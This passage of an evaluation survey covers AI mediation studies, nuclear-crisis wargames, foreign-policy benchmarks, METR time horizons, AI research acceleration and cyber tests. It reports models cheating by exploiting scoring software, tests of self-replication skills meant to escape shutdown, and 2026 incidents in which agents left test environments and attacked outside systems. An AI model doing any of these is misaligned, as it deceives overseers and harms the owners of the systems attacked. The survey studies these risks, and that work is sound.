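Mediators' gains were 19 to 64 points lower with competitive disputants and 14 to 67 points lower with accommodating ones. Accommodating people were surprisingly hard to help, perhaps partly because of how the gain is calculated. If they would reach 0.9 agreement without a mediator but reach only 0.8 with one, the gain is −100, even though they still agree on nearly everything.

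These results are weak evidence of how well the best AI available in June 2026 could mediate. Yun and colleagues tested only two proprietary models as mediators, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and both were small versions. They used the full GPT-5.4 to write the scenarios but did not test it as a mediator. The larger Qwen model had about twice the average gain of the smaller one, so a stronger model might well have closed more of the gap.

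It is harder to check whether the simulated disputants behave like people. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both sides, judged the results, and was one of the mediators. Replacing it as the judge only changed the average gain from 25.9 to 26.5. In a smaller test with three mediators, replacing it in the disputants' roles changed the size of the gains but left a similar pattern across conditions. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks, but all the replacements were language models too. SoCRATES also has no human mediators, so it can't show whether closing a third of the gap is good by human standards.

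### Professional mediators and real stakes

None of these experiments compared AI with professional mediators. The strongest human baseline is the trained and paid amateurs who competed with the Habermas Machine at writing statements. The novices in the jersey disputes are a much weaker baseline, because there is no clear evidence that they helped. In the live test, disputes with a novice ended in impasse slightly more often than disputes with no mediator. An AI could outperform these novices and still be far worse than a professional mediator.

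Professional mediators also do things that the experiments leave out. Losey, in *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?*, asked Lawrence Kolin, a Florida mediator who has handled thousands of cases, about *Robots in the Middle*. Kolin thought that AI would probably succeed in small cases, such as online purchases, but was less sure about a death, a defamation claim or a construction dispute with many parties. He stressed the trust that a mediator builds with the parties and the ability to read a room. He has an interest in the answer, but trust does affect what a mediator learns. Hale and Gratch showed their mediators what each side cared about most. In a real dispute, the parties may hide this until they trust the mediator not to pass it on.

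The stakes in these studies were also low. Hale and Gratch's sellers could earn at most $3 extra, which they lost if either side walked away. The people who used the Habermas Machine discussed real policies but had no power to change them, and nobody had to keep an agreement. A small-claims court could run a better test by randomly assigning willing parties to an AI or a professional mediator, then checking how many settled and how many had kept to the terms a year later.

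## Strategic judgment in crisis simulations and foreign-policy tests

*Strategic judgment* is the ability to choose well among courses of action when other parties will react and nobody can replay the situation. Researchers have tested language models in simulated wars and nuclear crises, and have had them advise governments in hundreds of invented disputes. These tests measured how readily the models escalate, how consistent they are, or how often their choices match people's. None of these measures shows whether the choices were good, so nobody can yet say whether AI has matched people at strategic judgment.

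Forecasting is only part of strategic judgment. An adviser might put the chance that a rival will blockade a port this year at 20%. The minister who has to prevent the blockade must also identify the options, work out how the rival would answer each, and decide which losses are acceptable. Researchers can eventually check the adviser's forecasts against events, but they can't tell from events whether the minister chose well, because nobody sees how the other options would have turned out.

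### How readily models escalate

The first widely cited tests looked for dangerous tendencies. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in simplified conflict scenarios and found that several tended to escalate.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions. The simulated and human players agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or just stated the team's actions. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

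Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Even with newer models, the wargame couldn't show whether a model that disagrees with the experts has made a mistake or had a better idea.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) replaced the wargame with multiple-choice questions, which are easier to repeat with each new model. Its 400 scenarios cover escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept its neighbour's position or surge troops into the disputed area. Inserting different countries into the scenarios, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico, produced 66,473 questions.

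The researchers put these questions to seven models in late 2024. Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Gemini 1.5 Pro also favoured force when it had only two options, but it mostly chose to threaten force when that was added as a third. How escalatory a model appears therefore depends partly on the options it is given.

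The advice also varied by country. When given two options, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Jensen and colleagues call this a bias, and the difference persisted when they kept only the scenarios that applied to all five countries. But the countries have different armed forces, allies and rivals, so different advice is not necessarily a mistake.

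A model that changes its advice when only the wording changes is easier to object to. Jensen and colleagues report that models did this in earlier wargame research. An adviser should be consistent in this sense, but consistency is not enough, because a model that recommended war every time would also be consistent. Jensen and colleagues accept that their questions have no objectively correct answers and present the results as a record of the models' preferences.

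### Simulated nuclear crises

One-off questions leave out much of what makes a crisis difficult, including bluffing, reputation and learning about an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) therefore had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a move with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and notified only the player whose move had changed.

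| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, with deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win columns leave out games that a model played against itself. Most nuclear use was tactical. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser attacks into it.

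Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of games and never beat another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and usually won. Payne concludes that safety testers should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario, since a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for a deadline effect is thin. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test), and the figure for Claude is the same. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

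The win rates are an even weaker measure of judgment. Every game had a winner, so a player who gave up territory to avoid a nuclear exchange counted as the loser. Payne calls GPT-5.2 "pathologically passive" in the games without a deadline. A leader who would rather lose a disputed region than fight a nuclear war might think GPT-5.2 played better than Claude, which won by threatening or using nuclear weapons in most of its games.

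The models made no concessions in about 650 moves, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation hard for the models to learn, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have discouraged concessions, because it rewarded winning and its instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No people played the game, so it is unknown whether they would have conceded more often.

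Payne also reports that when both sides found each other credible, conflict accelerated. That claim rests on one game that Claude played against itself, which turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2's game against itself had equally high credibility on both sides and lasted the full 40 turns. Gemini's game against itself had low credibility on both sides and turned nuclear on the first turn. Three games with such different results don't support a general claim about credibility.

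The games show that models with similar forecasting accuracy can have very different success in a conflict. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude's predictions of its opponents' moves were off by 85 points on average and GPT-5.2's by 97. Yet in games without a deadline, Claude won every time and GPT-5.2 lost every time. The direction of the errors may have mattered more than their size, because GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how far its opponents would escalate.

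### A crisis question with no answer key

Comparing models' choices with people's is one way to avoid treating victory as good judgment. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students in four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, the Arctic, Taiwan and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. All the exercises except the wildfire had a second round.

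In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreeing most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Choosing at random from menus of this size would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round agreement may be little better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people adapt differently as a crisis becomes more complex, but part of the difference probably has a simpler explanation. The researchers told each model to give both rounds of decisions, for every country, in a single answer, so the models made their second-round choices without knowing the results of the first. The students discussed those results before choosing again. A model that plays every country also faces much less uncertainty about its rivals than a group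 of students that plays only one.

The first economic decision for the United States in the Taiwan exercise shows why agreement is a poor way to judge whether an answer is correct. The instructors who wrote the options also rated the severity of each one.

| Option | Severity | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction members of the Chinese Communist Party | Low | The students, ChatGPT |
| Press allies to limit trade with China | Low to medium | Claude, Mistral, Qwen |
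| Cut exports of chip technology to China by 10% | Medium | Gemini |
| Cut those exports by 50% | Medium to high | Grok |
| Halt those exports completely | High | Nobody |

ChatGPT made the same choice as the students, and the other five models did not. Only one group of students played the United States, though, and another group might have pressed the allies instead. Solopova and colleagues don't report how often two groups of students agree, so even the best model's 54% agreement is hard to interpret. They acknowledge that agreement does not measure the quality of a decision.

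Severity is no better as a standard, because someone who fears provoking China would prefer ChatGPT's choice to Grok's, while someone who thinks weak measures invite an invasion would prefer Grok's.

Waiting to see what happens wouldn't show which answer was best either. Suppose the United States halves its exports and China leaves Taiwan alone for the next two years. The cut may have deterred an attack, or China may never have planned one. The cut may also have pushed China to build its own chip industry, which would leave the United States with less influence in a later crisis. To mark the answer, an examiner would need to know what would have followed from each of the other four options. The instructors could invent those outcomes, but the test would then measure whether a model shares their beliefs about China.

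The models' stated reasons don't fill the gap. Solopova and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the explanations and found mostly appeals to stability and cooperation, and little adversarial reasoning. But the most common category covered deterrence and the balance of power as well as de-escalation, so it may include some adversarial reasoning. GPT-5.2 and a Gemini 3 model also took part in Payne's games, where they wrote openly about exploiting an opponent's mistaken beliefs. How peaceful a model sounds seems to depend heavily on the exercise.

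### Three obstacles to scoring foreign policy

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) sorts the reasons such an answer key is so hard to write into three kinds, each of which appears in the Taiwan question.

They call the first *representation*. A board game has a fixed list of legal moves, but a real president could combine a small export cut with a private offer, a naval exercise and a promise to Japan. States can also negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. A test with five options therefore measures only a small part of the skill, and thinking of a better sixth option may be the most valuable part.

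Strategic judgment also involves *inference*, or working out the truth from unreliable information. China's leaders know things about their own intentions that outsiders don't, and they have reasons to mislead. No one can observe what would have happened under the options not taken. An examiner who writes the answer key years later still faces some of the same problems the president faced.

The last obstacle Pozniak and Sania identify is *specification*, or saying what counts as success. A government may want security, international legitimacy, economic advantage and re-election at once. They argue that choosing among these aims is partly political, so they would reward a system that makes the trade-offs and uncertainties clear over one that gives a single technical answer.

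Researchers can reduce each of these problems, but each fix has a drawback. They could let models propose their own actions, although someone would then have to decide what those actions led to. They could rerun a simulated crisis many times to compare the options, as ForecastBench-Sim does with a strategy game, but the results would hold only for the simulated world. They could also fix the objective in advance and test only how well a model achieves it.

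Inferring whether a decision was good is probably the hardest problem to remove, because it would remain even if everyone agreed on the options and the goal. It also applies to human leaders, because historians can't rerun their decisions. The lack of a human baseline is therefore not evidence that AI has poor strategic judgment. Tests of forecasting and classroom bargaining avoid the problem because they have known answers.

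### Expert marking as a substitute

Experienced practitioners can judge whether a plan meets a professional standard even when nobody can observe the right answer. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) took this approach to business decisions in *EuroExec*, for which 47 experts wrote 413 tasks based on real cases from their own careers in finance, marketing, business and product management.

Each task came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. A plan for a personnel decision in Germany, for example, might need to include consulting the works council, which represents employees. Two experts marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. A model solved a task if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least three out of five for qualities such as reasoning and practicality.

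Anthropic's Fable 5 solved the most tasks, at 56.9%. GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the other four models solved between 18% and 34%. Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the tasks. Their answers met the standard 92.4% of the time, and markers preferred them to every model's answer in 74% of rankings.

Much of this apparently large human lead may come from the test's design. The people who wrote the 33 expert answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew what the markers would look for. A fair human baseline would come from experts who saw only the question, as the models did.

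The tasks were also chosen to be hard for AI. Before accepting a question, Arnal and colleagues tested it on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had its author rewrite the question or checklist until that model met no more than 60% of the checklist on average. This took about 30 attempts per question. A model later needed the same 60% to solve the task, so the 56.9% figure doesn't measure the share of ordinary executive tasks that Fable 5 can handle.

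Markers often disagreed about which answers were best. The correlation between two markers' preference rankings was only 0.34, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The order of the models held up well when Arnal and colleagues checked it in several ways, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people. All five authors work for the company Sovrano AI, and no independent group has repeated the study yet.

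Even a fairer version of the test would measure only part of strategic judgment, because the markers assessed a written plan to which no competitor or regulator reacted. A plan could meet every item on the checklist and still fail once a rival cut its prices.

### Policies whose effects are known

For some past decisions, researchers know roughly what would have happened otherwise. For example, when a government introduced a policy in only some places, or by lottery, economists can estimate its effect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 such cases, asking which way each policy had moved the outcome.

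The models were right in 79.6% of 8,000 trials, and GPT-5.2 was right in 96.3%. The models got 98.7% of questions right when they only had to accept or reject a stated effect, but 69.3% when they had to say whether an outcome rose, fell or stayed the same. Two of the hardest cases had surprising results. In one, a study had found that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare led more parents to be late, and the models got this right 39% of the time.

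He concludes that models struggle to override their intuitions. The overall scores only weakly support this, since on the three-way questions the models scored 69% when the true result was counter-intuitive and 68% when it was obvious. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that asking a model to reason step by step helps less when the answer is surprising. This prompting raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious cases and by 14 on counter-intuitive ones.

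When the prompt falsely claimed that analysts agreed the policy had no effect, accuracy on the three-way questions fell to 34%, about the same as guessing. This result matters more for advising a government, because an adviser that defers so easily to a supposed consensus would be of little use to a minister whose officials are all making the same mistake.

Unlike the crisis simulations, this test has correct answers to score against. But He deliberately chose well-known studies that the models had probably seen in training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. He reports that models did no better on the most-cited studies, though 40 cases is a small sample for detecting such a pattern.

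The cases also lack an opponent. Parents may respond to a fine in unexpected ways, but they aren't trying to mislead the person who set it. GPT-5.2 did very well on these questions, yet in Payne's games it repeatedly underestimated opponents whose announcements didn't match their actions, so the two tests seem to measure different abilities.

### Scoring the parts of a decision

Pozniak and Sania found very few public tests of AI in foreign policy. They propose dividing a foreign ministry's work into smaller tasks that people can check, rather than creating a single score for diplomatic skill. A responsible official would put the results together.

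For the Taiwan question, one system might list the governments and companies that an export cut would affect, and examiners could count any it missed. Another might estimate the risk of escalation and link each claim to evidence. A third might draft policy options. Lawyers could check whether they were legal, and diplomats could check whether any peaceful options were missing. If the two countries reached an agreement, software could track whether each complied.

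*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 military scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. It scored narrow aspects of each plan, such as timing and the choice of target, and used legal experts' judgements to measure how often plans respected the laws of war. Small models designed to run on portable hardware broke those laws in up to about 70% of cases, while the best proprietary models mostly complied.

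That is useful to know before an army installs such a model. But to keep the scenarios manageable, Li and colleagues cut long wars down to single local engagements and deliberately left out the wider strategy. A plan can therefore be lawful and tactically sound in these scenarios even if the government should not be fighting the war.

A system may also handle the separate parts of a decision well and still decide badly. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real strike, so it would have passed a test of spotting the warning sign. But it predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked. Errors can also accumulate, so a system that gets each of five necessary steps right 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

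An official who reviews each step could catch some of these errors, which is why Pozniak and Sania insist on human control. But the official then supplies the strategic judgment, so the scores measure only how good an assistant the AI is. That is still worth measuring, because governments are more likely to use AI as an assistant than to let it decide, and a system that finds an overlooked option or a misread clause could prevent a war even if it lacks good strategic judgment.

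The bounded approach is therefore the best one available, as long as nobody treats a high score on the parts as proof of skill at the whole. It would also allow a fair human baseline. A ministry could give the same past crisis to two teams of officials, one with AI and one without, and have retired diplomats mark both sets of papers without knowing which team had used AI. The diplomats would still be judging how good the advice looked, because they couldn't see what it would have led to.

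## Autonomy measured by long tasks, self-replication tests and AI research

Autonomy is easier to score than strategic judgment, at least when software can check whether a model has finished the task. In 2023 the best models could do tasks of this kind that take a skilled person a few minutes, and in late 2026 they could do ones that take about a working week. They do much worse on everyday research inside AI companies, although they may already be speeding that research up considerably.

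### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, keeps the best-known record of AI autonomy. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

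1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with a scaffold, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

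The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/b).

METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that b is about 0.58, so the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On that curve, the model should complete about 39% of ten-hour tasks and fail about 9% of five-minute tasks.

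A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long people take to do the tasks, and agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed.

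### From minutes to days

METR (2026) published all of these estimates except the last in January 2026, when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The last comes from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
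| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 720 | 300 to 3,960 |

The horizon doubled about 5.93 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (log₂(214/3.5)). Those releases were 877 days apart, so each doubling took about 148 days on average.

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a line through many models instead of comparing two. The estimate is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. It depends heavily on the starting date, mainly because growth was uneven. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks, only half a doubling from GPT-4's. The horizon then doubled more than five times in the 15 months to GPT-5, or about once every 83 days. A line that starts in 2024 covers mostly this faster period.

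The choice of tasks also affects the results. On the older set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The January estimates in the table predate this correction.

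In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model usually fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the interval around its estimated horizon extends to 66 hours.

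METR also has to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring software instead of doing the task. Suppose a model passes four of its six attempts at a ten-hour task but cheats in two of those four. Its success rate is 67% if cheating counts as success, 50% if METR discards the two attempts, and 33% if it counts them as failures. If this happened across many long tasks, the model's horizon could be well above or well below ten hours depending on the rule. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

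In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the earlier series reasonably well. Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 40 hours takes about 3.5 doublings, and Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, which gives one doubling every 3.7 months. This is only a rough check because the tasks have changed.

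### How closely the tasks resemble real work

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the first point. Software scores every task, no other agents interfere, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require using a limited resource sparingly. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

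The human times may also be too long. The testers had never seen the projects, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project could finish sooner, and the same model would then have a shorter horizon.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. An employer would be unhappy with an engineer who failed half the time. But METR finds very similar growth at an 80% success rate, so the choice of threshold affects how capable models appear much more than how fast they seem to improve. A 50% success rate may also be enough for dangerous uses, because someone who can run an attack many times and loses little from each failure doesn't need every attempt to work.

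The limited range of tasks is a more serious problem for extrapolating the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful attempts. Autonomy may be growing more slowly in work whose results are hard to check.

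### Self-replication

A developer can switch off a model that misbehaves, but this would be much harder if the model had copied itself to machines the developer didn't control. To do that, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), acquire computing power, start a copy, and keep it running.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested advanced models on component skills they would need to replicate themselves. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute cautions that success in its controlled tests doesn't mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions, where it might also have to avoid detection.

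Even without that resistance, a model that succeeded at each of four independent stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, unless the failure alerted someone. The results are still a warning, because a model that has most of the component skills may need only a modest improvement in reliability to combine them. The results don't include a comparison with people, so they can't show when AI passed a human baseline.

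### Tests of AI research

By late 2024, AI agents had beaten human experts at short research tasks. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-preview with 61 machine-learning experts, who made 71 attempts at seven tasks under the same conditions. All the agents did better than the experts when both had two hours. The experts gained more from extra time, so the two-hour limit favoured the agents.

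A harder test in 2026 used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, which people would have achieved for around $3,750. GPT-5.5 managed about 1%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

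METR calls the budget at which a model and a person achieve equal improvements the *expenditure horizon*. The model achieves more for the same money only below this budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human costs are very uncertain. Improvements were also unusually hard to find in this contest, because volunteers had already made 82.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly.

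Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but METR's November assessment supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best agents can therefore carry out research that someone else has planned, but they are still poor at deciding what research is worth doing and judging the results.

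### AI research inside the companies

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

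OpenAI's later figures, in *Research acceleration* (2026), measure how often agents complete tasks on their own. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

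Some of the improvement may come from a change in what researchers delegate. If they learned to give agents more monitoring tasks and fewer coding tasks, the average would rise even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also said that people still supplied most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

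These figures imply a much shorter horizon than METR's tests do. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably no more than a few hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that the OpenAI figure is one thirty-third of what benchmark trends would predict.

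Part of that gap comes from whose working speed is used to measure task length. Naam notes that experts may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a newcomer more than two and a half hours. That still leaves a threefold difference, which the messiness of real work could explain. METR's horizon is therefore likely to run well ahead of what companies experience, which matters when using it to predict when AI will automate research.

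AI can still greatly speed up a company's research without agents that work alone. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), Anthropic denied in its August 2026 risk report that its models had reached this threshold. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks.

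METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone had raised the pace by roughly 70%.

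That seems to contradict Anthropic's August finding. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But METR looked at later data and included models that Anthropic hadn't released. An earlier estimate, in the Haiku 5.5 documentation, was 1.7 times. With a range that extends down to 1.3, Anthropic could also easily have been right in August.

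METR itself gives several other reasons for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

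OpenAI's numbers show no comparable jump. Its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the period since late 2024. The difference between the companies may be real, or Anthropic's recent growth may look more dramatic because it started slowly.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In staff polls, employees using the newest internal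 model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

AI assistance has therefore probably made a real difference at Anthropic, but a sustained doubling is not yet established. If confirmed, it will matter more than any single time horizon for the order in which capabilities arrive. Faster AI research could bring forward coordination skills as well as dangerous capabilities, though developers would have to direct some of the effort towards coordination.

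### Agents acting without authorisation

In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked outside systems, as Finance.ua's *OpenAI заявила, что создала ИИ-стажера, способного самостоятельно проводить исследования* reports. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the affected service and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

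A time horizon measures what a model can do when someone assigns it a task. These agents took unauthorised actions on real systems, so the incidents are evidence of how models behave as well as what they can do. The incidents also weaken the argument that autonomy exists only in tidy test environments, since the agents attacked systems belonging to working organisations.

However, the incidents don't show that a model can replicate itself or stay out of human control for long. They can't extend METR's series either, because nobody timed skilled people on the same actions. The number of known incidents could rise even if the models stayed the same, because it depends on how many agents companies run, what access they give them, and how closely they watch them.

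## Cyber capability in attack exercises and government tests

In early 2024, the best AI models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. By December 2026, two OpenAI models could take control of a simulated company network that had serious defences and no deliberately planted weakness. They did this without human help, though no security team was trying to stop them. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI to attack more targets more quickly, but nobody has measured how much extra harm this causes.

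### Three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenges | A model looks for a weakness in a small test system and retrieves a hidden "flag" that proves it succeeded | Linking dozens of steps across a network |
| Network exercises | A model tries to take over a simulated company network, known as a cyber range | Usually active defenders, ordinary users, and any penalty for setting off alarms |
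| Real operations | Investigators work out afterwards how attackers used AI | A comparison with the same attack without AI, and attacks that nobody detected |

Real operations give the most direct evidence of harm, but an investigator who sees thousands of automated requests to a victim's server may not know how many people were directing them.

### Single challenges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, at first by questioning them in chat. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such challenges 73% of the time. "Expert-level" refers to the challenges' difficulty, so this figure doesn't show whether the model beats experts.

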